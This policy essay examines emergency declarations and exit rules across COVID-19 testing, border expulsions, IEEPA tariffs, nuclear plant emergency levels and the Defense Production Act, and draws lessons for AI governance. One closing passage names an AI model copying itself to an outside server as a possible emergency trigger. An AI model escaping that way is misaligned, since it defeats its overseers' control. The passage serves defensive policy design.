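University and hospital laboratories often design tests for their own patients. The FDA maintained that it could regulate these tests but for decades had mostly chosen not to. It made no such exception for tests for a disease under an emergency declaration. Once Azar had made the faster emergency authorization available, the FDA expected every laboratory to obtain it, including those that ordinarily would not have needed authorization.

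This might not have mattered if the CDC's test had worked, but many state laboratories soon found that one part of the kit gave false signals on samples containing no virus. The CDC disclosed the problem on February 12. For most of the month, only a handful of states could run the test, and the others had to send samples to the CDC in Atlanta.

Alex Greninger, a virologist at the University of Washington in Seattle, had meanwhile developed his own test. When he emailed his application to the FDA, officials told him he also had to mail a paper copy and a disc. They later asked him to show that the test would not react to the viruses that cause SARS and MERS, samples of which were hard to get. On February 24 the association of state public health laboratories asked the FDA to let its members make their own tests. The FDA changed its policy on February 29 so that certified laboratories could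 check a test themselves, start using it and apply for authorization within 15 business days. Greninger's laboratory began testing patients on March 2.

The United States and South Korea both confirmed their first cases around January 20. South Korea authorized its first commercial test on February 4, encouraged several companies to make more, and had tested tens of thousands of people by the end of the month. By then the United States had tested far fewer, and the virus was already spreading in the Seattle area.

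The trigger and the first authorization both worked quickly, but the trigger also restricted testing. Tests that had been allowed unless the FDA objected were now banned until the FDA agreed. This also left the country dependent on one supplier, so a single faulty component could delay testing for nearly everyone.

The FDA had reason to be cautious, because a false negative can send an infectious person home to their family. FDA officials later reported that 82 of the first 125 laboratory applications they examined had problems with the test's design or the evidence that it worked. In March 2020 the agency let companies sell antibody tests, which check for past infection, without authorization. So many poor ones appeared that it tightened the rules again in May.

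That is good evidence for checking tests, but weaker evidence for making laboratories wait. The check did not catch the fault in the CDC's kits, and the policy of February 29 kept the review while letting testing start. The declaration was also not the only cause of the delay in testing. For most of February, the CDC recommended testing only people who had been to China or had been in contact with a known case, and laboratories were short of supplies.

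The restriction may have been unlawful. In March 2025 a federal court in Texas ruled that the FDA has no authority to regulate laboratories' own tests as medical devices.

### Border expulsions and evictions

Two other pandemic measures relied on a 1944 public health law. One section, in Title 42 of the US Code, lets the government keep people out of the country when a disease abroad creates a serious danger. In March 2020 the CDC used it to let border agents expel migrants immediately, usually without a chance to ask for asylum. The Associated Press later reported that the CDC's own experts had seen no valid health reason for the order and that Vice President Mike Pence had told the agency's director to issue it anyway. Agents carried out about 2.8 million expulsions, including repeat expulsions of the same people.

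In April 2022 the CDC concluded that the order was no longer necessary. Several states sued to keep it, and a federal judge in Louisiana blocked the CDC from ending it because the agency had not first asked for public comments, although it had not waited for comments before starting the expulsions either. When the Supreme Court also kept the policy in place that December, Justice Neil Gorsuch objected that "the current border crisis is not a COVID crisis." Expulsions continued until the health emergency expired in May 2023, more than a year after the CDC had decided to stop them. Most exit rules guard against officials who hold on to a power too long, but this one prevented officials from giving up a power they no longer wanted.

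Another section of the 1944 law lets the CDC make rules it judges necessary to stop disease from spreading between states. In September 2020 the CDC used this power to ban many evictions, arguing that people who lost their homes would crowd in with relatives or move into shelters. The Supreme Court left the ban in place in June 2021, but only because Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who thought it unlawful, expected it to lapse within weeks. The CDC then issued a new ban covering most of the country, and in August the Court ended it by six votes to three. The law gives examples of what the CDC may do, such as fumigating buildings and destroying infected animals, and the majority thought a nationwide ban on evictions was too different from these.

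The danger was real here, and the ban may well have reduced infections, but the Court objected that the power did not cover the ban. A standby power can therefore fail in court during a real emergency if its drafters leave its scope vague, and by then officials may have lost months they could have used to ask for a better law.

### Emergency tariffs

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets the president respond to an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes mainly from abroad. In 2025 Trump declared emergencies over illegal drugs and the trade deficit. He then imposed tariffs of 25% on most Canadian and Mexican goods, 10% on most Chinese goods and at least 10% on imports from all trading partners. The Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) recounts how quickly he changed them. In April 2025 he raised one of the tariffs on Chinese goods from 34%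 to 84%, and to 125% the next day, which brought the total on most of those goods to 145%.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) does not mention tariffs. The government based its tariffs on the act's power to "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property, but the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 on February 20, 2026, that these words do not authorize tariffs. Congress has always used explicit language and set strict limits when giving presidents power over tariffs, and no earlier president had found such a power in IEEPA. Three of the six justices in the majority also applied the "major questions" doctrine, which requires clear authorization from Congress for decisions of vast importance, and said it covers emergency laws too.

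A court can end the misuse of a power, but slowly. Businesses had paid the tariffs for roughly a year before the court ruled. The customs agency expects to refund about $166 billion, according to Chachko, but the businesses' customers may never recover what they paid in higher prices.

The ruling also left the emergency declarations in place, because the justices decided what IEEPA allows and did not decide whether the trade deficit was an emergency. Trump renewed the trade emergency on March 24. Courts often treat a declaration as a political question that they should not review, so judges have very little to examine when a power requires only a declaration, as nearly 100 do.

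Chachko proposes a partial solution she calls authority-matching. When a president uses a broad emergency law in a new way, courts should ask whether a narrower law normally governs the subject and, if so, presume that Congress did not mean the emergency law to override it. Tariffs, for example, have their own laws with caps and time limits. She thinks this works better than the major questions doctrine, because a response to a real emergency is nearly always a major question, and Congress writes emergency laws broadly since it cannot foresee every crisis. But the presumption would not help when a president uses a power exactly as written and only the emergency is doubtful.

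### Exit rules

Many reformers want emergencies to end unless a majority of both houses of Congress votes to continue them. Congress now needs two-thirds of both houses to end an emergency that the president wants to keep.

The ARTICLE ONE Act, introduced in 2019, would have ended most new emergencies after 30 days unless Congress voted to approve them. It exempted those based only on IEEPA, so it would have covered the border wall emergency but not most of the emergencies now in force. The Brennan Center also recommended a 30-day limit to the Senate in May 2024. In 2022 the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, proposed a 90-day limit on new IEEPA emergencies and a ban on using IEEPA for tariffs. *The Constitution and Emergencies*, from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, suggests a two-year limit on any emergency that a president declares.

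The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed a more demanding system in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), written with terrorist attacks in mind. The president could act alone for a week or two. A simple majority of Congress could then extend the emergency for two months, but each further two-month extension would need a larger majority, rising to 60%, 70% and finally 80%. Ackerman argued that a simple majority vote is a weak check because most legislators will support a president just after an attack. Raising the threshold would allow a progressively smaller minority to block an extension, and he thought the minority would be the most likely to notice that the danger had passed.

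| Rule | First deadline | What continuing requires |
|---|---|---|
| Current federal law | 1 year | A notice from the president |
| Brennan Center | 30 days | Approval by Congress |
| Cato Institute, for new IEEPA emergencies | 90 days | Approval by Congress, then again every year |
| Heritage Foundation | 2 years | Not allowed |
| Ackerman | 1–2 weeks | 50%, 60%, 70%, then 80% of Congress, every two months |
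| Pennsylvania since 2021 | 21 days | Approval by the state legislature |

Federal reform has made little progress. The ARTICLE ONE Act cleared committees in December 2024 but did not become law, according to Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *The Dangerous Normalization of Emergency Powers*. The Trade Review Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in April 2025, would end new tariffs after 60 days unless Congress approved them. In *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers*, Somin (2026) argues that presidents have too often tried to turn emergency powers into blank checks. He and fellow law professor Joshua Braver want short expiry periods, approval by Congress and closer review by courts, according to EconoTimes' *Somin Urges Congress to Set Tighter Limits on U.S. Emergency Powers* (2026). But the president can veto any such bill, which makes the problem that *Chadha* created harder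 to fix.

### Would strict limits cause misses?

The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argued in *Terror in the Balance* (2007) that legislators and judges know too little and move too slowly to second-guess the executive in a crisis. If they are right, a strict exit rule would sometimes end a power while the danger was still growing.

Congress can be slow. In October 2023 the House had no Speaker for 22 days and could pass almost nothing. An emergency declared on the day the House removed its Speaker would have expired under Ackerman's rule before members could vote on it. A 30-day limit would have left them eight days to vote after the House elected a new Speaker.

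Long emergencies are a greater problem for Ackerman's proposal. Under his schedule, the COVID-19 emergency of March 2020 would have needed 80% support from about late September, before the first vaccine and the worst winter of the pandemic, so 21 senators could have ended it. That seems too strict for a declaration that mostly relaxed rules for hospitals. It makes more sense for detention without trial, the kind of power that worried Ackerman, and lawmakers could require the rising majorities only for powers that coerce people.

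The Congressional Budget Office expected Congress to approve most emergency declarations under the ARTICLE ONE Act, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2019). This suggests that approval votes would block few justified declarations, but it also implies that the law would stop fewer abuses than its supporters hope.

In May 2021 Pennsylvania voters adopted strict limits on disaster declarations. A governor's declaration now ends after 21 days unless the legislature extends it, and the legislature can end one without the governor's signature. When a section of Interstate 95 collapsed in Philadelphia in June 2023, Governor Josh Shapiro declared a disaster, and crews reopened the road 12 days after the collapse, well within the limit. With a slower danger, however, a declaration can lapse while the danger continues. The legislature let the state's opioid declaration lapse in August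 2021, a year in which more than 5,000 Pennsylvanians died of overdoses. The lapse may have made little difference to those deaths, because the declaration had been in force since 2018 without ending the epidemic.

A strict limit can also push officials toward a looser law. South Africa's constitution has a milder version of Ackerman's idea. A state of emergency lasts 21 days, the first extension needs a majority of the National Assembly, and later ones need 60%. When COVID-19 arrived, the government instead declared a "state of disaster" under an ordinary statute. A minister could extend that a month at a time without a vote, and it lasted two years.

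### What would carry over to AI

The testing failure suggests that an AI emergency law should say what stays legal after the trigger is met. If the law required official permission to work on a dangerous model, it could stop the outside researchers best placed to find the fault. It should let qualified people start at once and report afterward. Lawmakers should also check which broader powers an AI law would leave available. In August 2023 President Biden declared a national emergency to restrict American investment in Chinese AI, so a president who finds the trigger in an AI law too strict may try IEEPA instead. Short deadlines with a vote would suit an order to shut down a system, but some AI dangers may never clearly end, because people can keep copies of a model indefinitely. Those dangers need permanent rules, which Congress could write during the first extension.

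## Emergency levels at nuclear plants

Staff at a US nuclear plant use a written list of conditions to decide when to declare an emergency, whereas a US president can declare one without meeting any definition. Each plant has two layers of triggers. Sensors shut the reactor down automatically when they detect certain kinds of trouble. If the trouble continues, the manager on duty must check the list and declare an emergency, so that officials can shelter or evacuate people nearby. The automatic shutdowns worked at Three Mile Island in 1979 and at Fukushima in 2011, but in both accidents people took hours to declare an emergency.

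### Automatic shutdown

A reactor makes heat by splitting uranium atoms in a chain reaction, and control rods stop the reaction by absorbing the particles that sustain it. In the most common type of reactor, electromagnets hold the rods above the core. If the magnets lose power, the rods drop and end the chain reaction within a few seconds.

The indicators include the reactor's power and the pressure of its cooling water. Many plants have four separate sensors for each indicator and shut down when any two of them cross the threshold. Suppose each sensor has a 1% chance of giving a false signal and a 1% chance of failing to respond to real danger. With a single sensor, the chance of a false alarm and the chance of a miss would both be 1%. With four, a false alarm takes two false signals and a miss takes three failures:

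false alarm ≈ 6 × 0.01² = 0.06%

miss ≈ 4 × 0.01³ = 0.0004%

Unlike a change of threshold, this voting system reduces both kinds of error.

The calculation assumes that the parts fail independently, and sometimes they don't. In February 1983, sensors at the Salem plant in New Jersey correctly signaled for a shutdown, but both circuit breakers that should have cut power to the magnets stuck. The plant had maintained both badly. An operator shut the reactor down by hand about 25 seconds later, and the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) later required backup equipment of a different kind.

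After a reactor shuts down, radioactive material in its fuel keeps producing heat, at about 6% of the reactor's full power at first and around 1% several hours later. In a large reactor, 1% is about 30 megawatts, which can melt the fuel if cooling stops. No automatic system can evacuate a town, so someone has to decide when a problem at the plant has become a danger to the public.

### Four levels and a written list

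The NRC's *Emergency Classification* sets out four levels of emergency. Each plant has a list of conditions, called emergency action levels, for each level. The table shows how losing electricity, which powers the cooling pumps, raises a plant's emergency level under the industry's standard list.

| Level | General meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual event | Safety may be getting worse | No power from the grid for 15 minutes |
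| Alert | Safety is, or may be, substantially worse | Only one source of power left for 15 minutes |
| Site area emergency | Major safety functions have failed or probably will | No grid or generator power for 15 minutes |
| General emergency | The core is melting or soon may be, and radiation may escape | No such power, and little prospect of restoring it within about four hours |

A shift manager can check most of these conditions against instruments and a clock. *Appendix E to Part 50* of the Code of Federal Regulations requires plants to use readings from inside the plant as well as radiation monitors, because an alarm triggered only when radiation reached the fence would give little lead time. The plant must agree on the initial list of conditions with state and local governments, get the NRC's approval and review the list with those governments every year.

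Under the standard list, the shift manager may also declare an emergency over a condition that isn't listed, but has no permission to ignore one that is. The manager can therefore use discretion only to do more than the list requires, whereas bank regulators setting the countercyclical buffer can depart from their guide in either direction.

Once instruments show that the plant has met an action level, the staff have 15 minutes to assess the situation and declare the emergency. The regulation forbids them to use this time as a "grace period" to fix the fault and avoid a declaration. They then have 15 minutes to notify state and local authorities, who should be able to send most of the public a first warning in about 15 more. Even if each step takes the full time, most people near the plant should be warned within about 45 minutes. The plant notifies the NRC after the state and local authorities,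 and within an hour of the declaration, according to the eCFR. This order makes sense because state and local officials decide on evacuations.

The list produces some false alarms, mostly with minor consequences. An NRC review of 2020 counted seven unusual events at power reactors and judged that two would probably not have required a declaration under a newer version of the list. An unusual event mainly leads to phone calls and extra staff, so plants can tolerate a low threshold for this lowest level. WHO's committee had no such lower level in January 2020.

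### Exercises

Before a new plant operates, its staff must pass an emergency exercise. After that, they hold a graded exercise every two years, normally with state and local agencies. The staff get simulated readings and must choose the right emergency level, notify the right people and recommend what the public should do. The scenarios vary over an eight-year cycle and include an armed attack. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) assesses how the outside agencies perform. If the NRC finds that a plant's preparations no longer give reasonable assurance of protecting the public, and the problem is not fixed within four months, the NRC must decide whether to shut the plant down.

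These requirements have stopped at least one plant from opening. The owner of the Shoreham plant, on Long Island, spent more than $5 billion building it. In 1983 the surrounding county concluded that it could not evacuate people safely and refused to take part in emergency planning. The plant never sold electricity commercially, and in 1989 its owner agreed to close it. The rule gave local officials an effective veto, which supporters of nuclear power considered an abuse. But an emergency declaration at Shoreham would have relied on the county's police and bus drivers, and the county had said the plan would not work.

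### Three Mile Island, 1979

The accident at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, began before the four levels existed. The plant's simpler emergency plan had a "site emergency" and a more serious "general emergency."

| March 28, 1979 | Event |
|---|---|
| 4:00 a.m. | Pumps fail and the reactor shuts down automatically within seconds; a relief valve opens and sticks |
| 6:22 a.m. | Operators close a backup valve and stop the leak |
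| About 6:56 a.m. | A supervisor declares a site emergency |
| 7:02 a.m. | The plant calls the state emergency agency |
| 7:24 a.m. | The station manager declares a general emergency |

Cooling water escaped through the stuck valve for more than two hours, and about half the core eventually melted. President Jimmy Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College, to find out why. The commission reported in October 1979 that the operators had not understood that they were losing water. A light in the control room had gone out when the system sent the valve a signal to close, and they took this to mean that the valve had closed. More than 100 alarms sounded in the first few minutes, with no way to silence the unimportant ones. The operators had also learned in training to worry about overfilling the system, so they cut back the emergency water supply that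 would have protected the core.

The commission blamed the operators' mistakes largely on poor training, confusing procedures and a badly designed control room. It also found that the industry and the NRC had failed to pass on a warning from 1977, when the same kind of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and operators also cut back the emergency water. That reactor was running at low power, and its operators found the problem in time.

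The late declaration probably did little harm to people outside the plant, because the thick containment building held in most of the radioactive material. The commission expected the health effects of the radiation to be negligible. Two days later, a helicopter measured 1,200 millirem an hour directly above a vent at the plant. NRC officials near Washington mistook this for a reading beyond the site and recommended evacuating people up to ten miles downwind. Governor Dick Thornburgh held off while his staff checked, then advised pregnant women and young children within five miles to leave. About 144,000 people left the area. The late declaration was a miss and the evacuation recommendation was close to a false alarm, and both happened because people misunderstood what an instrument was measuring.

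The NRC proposed new emergency planning rules in December 1979, discussed them at four regional workshops in January 1980 and adopted them later that year. The rules introduced the four emergency levels, planning zones of about ten miles around each plant and a 15-minute limit for notifying local authorities after declaring an emergency. A separate 15-minute limit for making the declaration was only guidance until 2011, when the NRC made it a requirement. Until then, a plant could declare an emergency three hours late and still meet the notification limit.

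### Fukushima, 2011

Japan's law had a trigger that should have been almost automatic. Once a plant reported certain conditions, the industry minister was supposed to tell the prime minister at once, and the prime minister to declare an emergency at once. The declaration set up the government's emergency headquarters and allowed it to order evacuations.

| March 11, 2011 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:46 p.m. | An earthquake strikes; the three operating reactors shut down automatically |
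| About 3:36 p.m. | The tsunami floods the plant and knocks out its generators |
| 3:42 p.m. | The operator, TEPCO, reports the loss of power |
| 4:45 p.m. | TEPCO reports that it cannot confirm emergency cooling at two reactors |
| 5:42 p.m. | The industry minister asks Prime Minister Naoto Kan to declare an emergency |
| 7:03 p.m. | Kan declares a nuclear emergency |
| 8:50 p.m. | Fukushima prefecture orders an evacuation within 2 km |
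| 9:23 p.m. | The national government orders an evacuation within 3 km |

TEPCO made its 4:45 report partly because the flood had cut power to the instruments and staff could not read the water level in the reactors. They were right to treat the missing reading as a reason to report an emergency. The American list similarly includes the loss of control room instruments among its action levels.

The government then took two hours and 18 minutes to declare an emergency. Its investigation committee found that Kan questioned officials about the state of the reactors and the legal basis for a declaration, then left to meet other party leaders before the matter was settled. A separate commission set up by Japan's parliament concluded in 2012 that Kan and his advisers did not properly understand that the emergency response depended on the declaration. Kan had led a national drill five months before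 the accident, based on a cooling failure at another plant, but later told parliament that he did not remember the details. A drill may not prepare a leader to make the decision if it lets him follow a script.

It is hard to show that an earlier declaration would have reduced anyone's radiation dose, since radiation near the plant did not rise noticeably until the next morning. But the delay used up lead time when it was most valuable. When the 9:23 order came, only about 20% of people in the town beside the plant knew there had been an accident, according to the parliamentary commission. Within a day, the government had to widen the evacuation to 10 km and then 20 km, well beyond the 8 to 10 km it had planned for.

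The rushed evacuation was also deadly. The commission counted at least 60 deaths by the end of March among patients from hospitals and nursing homes, some of whom had spent hours on buses without medical care. A false alarm at this level can therefore kill people, which is a good reason to set a higher threshold for a general emergency than for an unusual event. It is also a reason to declare earlier and move frail people more slowly.

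### The Pickering alert

On Sunday, January 12, 2020, at 7:23 a.m., phones across Ontario displayed an emergency alert that falsely reported an incident at the Pickering nuclear plant near Toronto. The province's emergency management agency found that an officer testing the alert system at a shift change had used the live version, thinking it was the training version.

The officer realized the mistake almost immediately, but the agency took 108 minutes to send a second alert canceling the first. Staff were unsure whether they were allowed to send one and how to word it. Over the next two days, people ordered more than 32,000 packs of the iodine tablets that Ontario offers to residents near nuclear plants, compared with the usual 100 to 200 orders a month. The province later separated the logins for training and live alerts.

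No indicator at the plant had moved, so a better threshold would not have helped. The agency raised the alarm by mistake during a test, and it had rehearsed how to start an alarm but not how to withdraw one. Exercises are still worth holding, but they need equipment that cannot alert the public by accident.

### Slower triggers and the action matrix

Emergency levels deal with danger that develops in minutes or hours. Since 2000, the NRC has had a separate system, the Reactor Oversight Process, for plants that deteriorate over months. According to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls*, it covers seven areas, including emergency preparedness.

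Plants report performance indicators, such as how often a reactor shuts down unexpectedly, and the NRC gives each one a color. For instance, more than three unplanned shutdowns in 7,000 hours of operation turns the indicator from green to white, and worse results turn it yellow or red. When the NRC introduced this indicator, the industry worried that counting manual shutdowns might make operators hesitate to shut a reactor down.

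Inspectors' findings get colors too, often based on how much a fault raises the yearly chance of damage to the core. An increase of less than one in a million is green, and more than one in 10,000 is red. The NRC then enters the indicators and findings in an action matrix, which prescribes the agency's response much as prompt corrective action does for banks.

| Column | Typical reason | Response |
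|---|---|---|
| 1 | Everything is green | Normal inspections |
| 2 | One or two whites | Extra inspection of the cause |
| 3 | Three whites in one area, or one yellow | Broader inspection |
| 4 | Several yellows, or one red | Inspection of the whole plant, often with formal orders |
| 5 | The NRC has lost confidence in the plant's safety | The plant may not operate |

A senior official can approve a different response but must give reasons in writing. A plant moves back toward the first column once it has fixed its problems and satisfied the inspectors. For 2025, 90 of the 95 reactors were in the first column and five were in the second, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*.

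Davis-Besse was in the first column in March 2002, when workers repairing the lid of the reactor vessel found a hole in it about the size of a football. Cooling water, which contains boric acid, had leaked through a cracked nozzle and eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining about a third of an inch thick was holding in the reactor's high-pressure water. The NRC later estimated that the lining might have lasted another two to 13 months. If it had burst, the plant would have had to rely on its emergency cooling.

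The damage had probably been growing for years while the indicators stayed green. Unexplained leakage had risen but remained well below the legal limit of one gallon a minute. More alarmingly, rust and boric acid were clogging the filters on the radiation monitors so quickly that workers changed them every day or two instead of about once a month, but the action matrix had no input for clogged filters.

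The NRC also had a direct warning, because similar cracks had appeared at other plants. In August 2001 it asked owners to inspect their nozzles by the end of the year. FirstEnergy, which owned Davis-Besse, wanted to wait until a planned shutdown in the spring. NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant but then settled for mid-February. The agency's inspector general concluded that they did so in large part to save the company money. GAO found in 2004 that the NRC should have prevented the damage but had relied on inaccurate and incomplete information about the plant.

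Davis-Besse stayed closed for two years, and the NRC gave the failure a red finding. It also ordered regular direct inspections of vessel lids at similar plants. In 2006 it added checks for a poor safety culture, meaning a workplace where people ignore problems or are afraid to report them. The lid inspections solved the problem of corroded lids. The safety culture checks are broader and might catch a different fault next time, but they depend more on inspectors' judgment.

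### Changes in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to rewrite its regulations and speed up reactor licensing. The NRC made some changes to its oversight that July, and in March 2026 it voted for a broader package. Together with earlier and planned changes, the package cuts routine inspection hours by 38%, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. Inspectors will document fewer minor findings and combine some inspections of emergency preparedness. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Calibrates Performance Deficiency Screening Under the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) dates the new guidance for screening inspectors' observations to May 18. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) reports that by 2028 the NRC will also stop leading security drills at plants and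 will watch the plants run their own.

The NRC's reason is that 25 years of data show that plants have improved and that some inspections rarely find anything. This is a sensible use of a long record, and each plant will keep its two resident inspectors. But Davis-Besse also had good results, and the useful clues there were minor oddities that nobody connected. If inspectors record fewer of these, the indicators may improve without the plants becoming safer.

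On July 1, 2026, the NRC (2026) proposed changes to emergency planning as part of a much larger rule, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*. Plants currently have a planning zone of about ten miles, in which authorities prepare to act immediately in a general emergency. Under the proposal, the zone for a new reactor would generally be between two and ten miles. Reactors producing less than 300 megawatts of heat, about a tenth as much as a large one, could end their zone at the site boundary. Existing plants could apply to shrink their zones if state, local and tribal authorities agreed. All reactors could also use the more flexible planning requirements that the NRC created in 2023 for small and advanced designs.

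A two-mile circle has 4% of the area of a ten-mile one. The NRC argues that the ten-mile distance, which dates from a 1978 study, is too cautious, and that evacuating people who are in little danger can do more harm than good. The hospital deaths at Fukushima support the argument about evacuation. The NRC adds that officials could extend their response beyond the zone in a real accident. Japan's government did this, but it had to improvise. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, had already criticized a separate plan to license new reactors without emergency plans for the surrounding area. Common Dreams quotes him as saying that past disasters show the need for a "robust and workable emergency plan." His objection is stronger for large reactors, because small ones contain less radioactive material.

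The proposal would also loosen the rules on exercises. A new plant must currently hold its first exercise within the two years before it gets its license or loads fuel. The NRC would drop that time limit and let an existing plant's exercise count for a new reactor beside it. It would also no longer require people from outside a plant's emergency program to review the whole program, because it considers its own oversight sufficient. But the NRC is also cutting its inspections of emergency preparedness, which makes that argument less convincing.

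The four levels and the 15-minute limits would remain. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), which promotes advanced reactors, listed December 29, 2026, as the planned date for the final rule. On October 22, the NRC called a different rule the first major change to its reactor regulations completed under Trump's order (*NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing*, 2026), so the emergency planning changes were still pending.

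### What would carry over to AI

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Some of them recommend deciding in advance on risk thresholds and on which incidents AI developers must report. Emergency action levels could be a model for wording such a list. "A model has copied itself to an outside server" is much easier to check than "a company has lost control of a model," and a failure of the monitoring system should count as a trigger too. AI thresholds would be less reliable than nuclear ones, because nuclear engineers know the physics of their reactors and have decades of operating data, while Hatz notes that AI systems are opaque and change quickly. An AI company would also have the plant operator's conflict of interest, because it would have to declare the emergency and bear much of the cost. A deadline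 with no grace period and inspectors on site would help, but Davis-Besse shows that a regulator can start worrying about the company's costs too. Government officials who would have to act on a declaration should take part in the drills and make the decisions themselves.

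## The Defense Production Act and other wartime economic powers

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the US government put its orders ahead of other customers' and pay companies to expand their factories. Congress passed it less than three months after the Korean War began. Staff at a nuclear plant must check their instruments against a written list, but a president can usually invoke the Act by finding only that something is necessary for "national defense." Presidents have applied that phrase to ventilators, baby formula and gas pipelines. They have had little trouble using the Act, but limiting it to the purposes Congress intended has been harder.

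### What the Act allows

The original Act had seven titles, including powers to seize property and fix prices and wages. Four expired in 1953, and three remain.

Under Title I, a company that receives a priority order must generally accept it, and must fill it ahead of other work if that is the only way to deliver on time. Suppose a factory makes 100 pumps a month and has promised them all to farmers. If the Navy places a priority order for 40, the farmers get 60 that month. The factory passes the priority on to its suppliers, so a steel mill must also put the metal for those 40 pumps first. The Act protects the factory if the farmers sue over the delay. Anyone who willfully disobeys risks a fine of up to $10,000 and a year in prison.

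The Pentagon places roughly 300,000 priority orders a year, mostly for ordinary military goods. At that rate, Title I is closer to a purchasing rule than a standby power. Because it is used constantly, officials and suppliers already know the procedure when a war starts, but hardly anyone asks whether a particular order is necessary.

Title III pays for production through loans, loan guarantees, advance purchases and subsidies. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains that before buying or subsidizing anything, the president must normally determine that certain conditions exist, and that spending more than $50 million on one shortage requires an act of Congress. But the president can waive both requirements during a national emergency or to avert a severe shortage, and presidents do so fairly regularly.

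Title VII contains the definitions, lets the government demand information from companies, and lets competitors cooperate on defense needs without breaking antitrust law.

### How far "national defense" stretches

The Act's definition of national defense covers military and energy production, homeland security, space, stockpiling and "any directly related activity." Congress added emergency preparedness in 1994 and the protection of critical infrastructure in 2003.

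Because energy production is on the list, presidents with opposite energy policies can rely on the same wording in the Act. In 2022 President Biden invoked it to make more solar panels and heat pumps. In April 2026 President Trump found that natural gas pipelines, processing and storage were essential to national defense. By October his administration was using the Act to raise gasoline and diesel output, though experts were skeptical of the plan, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas*. The same month, Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reported that funds under the Act were going to a pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York. Law professor Dan Farber's *Would You Believe that, by Law, Renewables are a National Defense Priority?* (2026) finds that the Act gives renewable energy that status too.

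Other recent uses are closer to the Act's original purpose. War with Iran had depleted American stocks of interceptor missiles and other munitions, according to The National's *Trump uses Cold War-era law to boost US weapon supplies* (2026). On June 11, 2026, Trump found that conditions "may pose a direct threat to the national defense or its preparedness programs," as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*. The Act requires this finding before competing companies can start planning together.

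Rare earth metals, which go into missiles and fighter jets, are also a reasonable defense concern. Although the Act does not mention buying shares, the Pentagon used Title III in July 2025 to buy $400 million of stock in MP Materials, a rare earth mining company, and was set to become its largest shareholder.

In *The Defense Production Act*, a Cato Institute essay, Grabow (2026) calls the law a general-purpose tool that both parties have used to subsidize favored industries. That seems right about Title III. The trigger does not distinguish a missile shortage from an unpopular gasoline price, because both fit the definition.

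A bill that a House committee approved 41–0 in April 2026 would limit the president's use of Title I to addressing a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. The Congressional Research Service thinks this could restrict the president, although the effect may be small because presidents can declare a national emergency so easily. The bill would restrict Title III more effectively by abolishing the waivers, although it would also drop the requirement for an act of Congress.

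### Frequent expiry dates

Most of the Act expires unless Congress renews it, and Congress has renewed parts of it at least 53 times since 1950. Congress has also let the Act lapse at least twice in the past 40 years. The first lapse, from October 1990 to August 1991, spanned the whole Gulf War, and President George H. W. Bush used other laws to keep giving military orders priority.

The second lapse began in October 2025, during a government shutdown. A law passed that November extended the Act to January 30, 2026 (Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2025), and a defense bill in December moved the date to September 30. In early September, the president signed a stopgap spending law (GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*) that extended the Act to December 11, 2026 (ASA's *Congress Advances Stopgap Funding Bill Through December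 11*). In early December, the Act was set to expire again within days unless Congress extended it.

This exit rule forces Congress to look at the Act regularly. But legislators have often attached the renewal to a much larger bill that they needed to pass for other reasons, which gives them little chance to change the Act. The expiry dates also don't depend on the level of danger, so the Act can lapse during a war or stay in force through years of peace.

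### What the Act added during COVID-19

On March 27, 2020, President Trump ordered the health department to use the Act to make General Motors build ventilators, complaining that the company "was wasting time." The project was already under way. GM and Ventec, a small ventilator maker, had announced a week earlier that they would work together, and GM was preparing a factory in Kokomo, Indiana. On April 8 the department signed a priority contract for 30,000 ventilators at $489 million, or about $16,000 each. The law gave GM a guaranteed buyer and first claim on parts that other manufacturers also wanted.

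GM and Ventec delivered a first batch of about 6,000 ventilators by early June and finished the contract around the end of August. By then the first wave of the epidemic had passed and doctors were putting fewer patients on ventilators, so many of the machines went into the national stockpile. The department canceled much of a separate order from Philips. Risking an oversupply was still sensible in March, when hospitals in Italy were running out of ventilators, but there was too little time for new production to help much with the first wave.

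It is harder to tell how much the Act increased the supply of N95 respirators, the masks that protect health workers, because companies were already acting on their own. 3M had doubled its worldwide output to about 100 million a month before Trump invoked the Act against it on April 2. The company said the administration had also asked it to stop exporting respirators to Canada and Latin America, and warned that other countries might retaliate. On April 6, 3M and the administration agreed that the company would import 166.5 million respirators over three months, mostly from China, and could keep exporting.

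That agreement brought supplies to the United States but did not create new capacity. Title III contracts worth $133 million with 3M and two other companies did add capacity, and the Pentagon expected them to yield 39 million more respirators within 90 days.

Priority orders probably mattered more for vaccines, because manufacturers were competing for the same filters, bags and chemicals. GAO reported in February 2021 that one company was waiting four to twelve weeks for items that had previously shipped within a week. By December 2020 the government had put priority ratings on 18 supply contracts for vaccine companies. The companies had released about 64 million doses by the end of January, roughly a third of the number they were contracted to provide by the end of March. GAO's figures do not show how many of those doses depended on the ratings.

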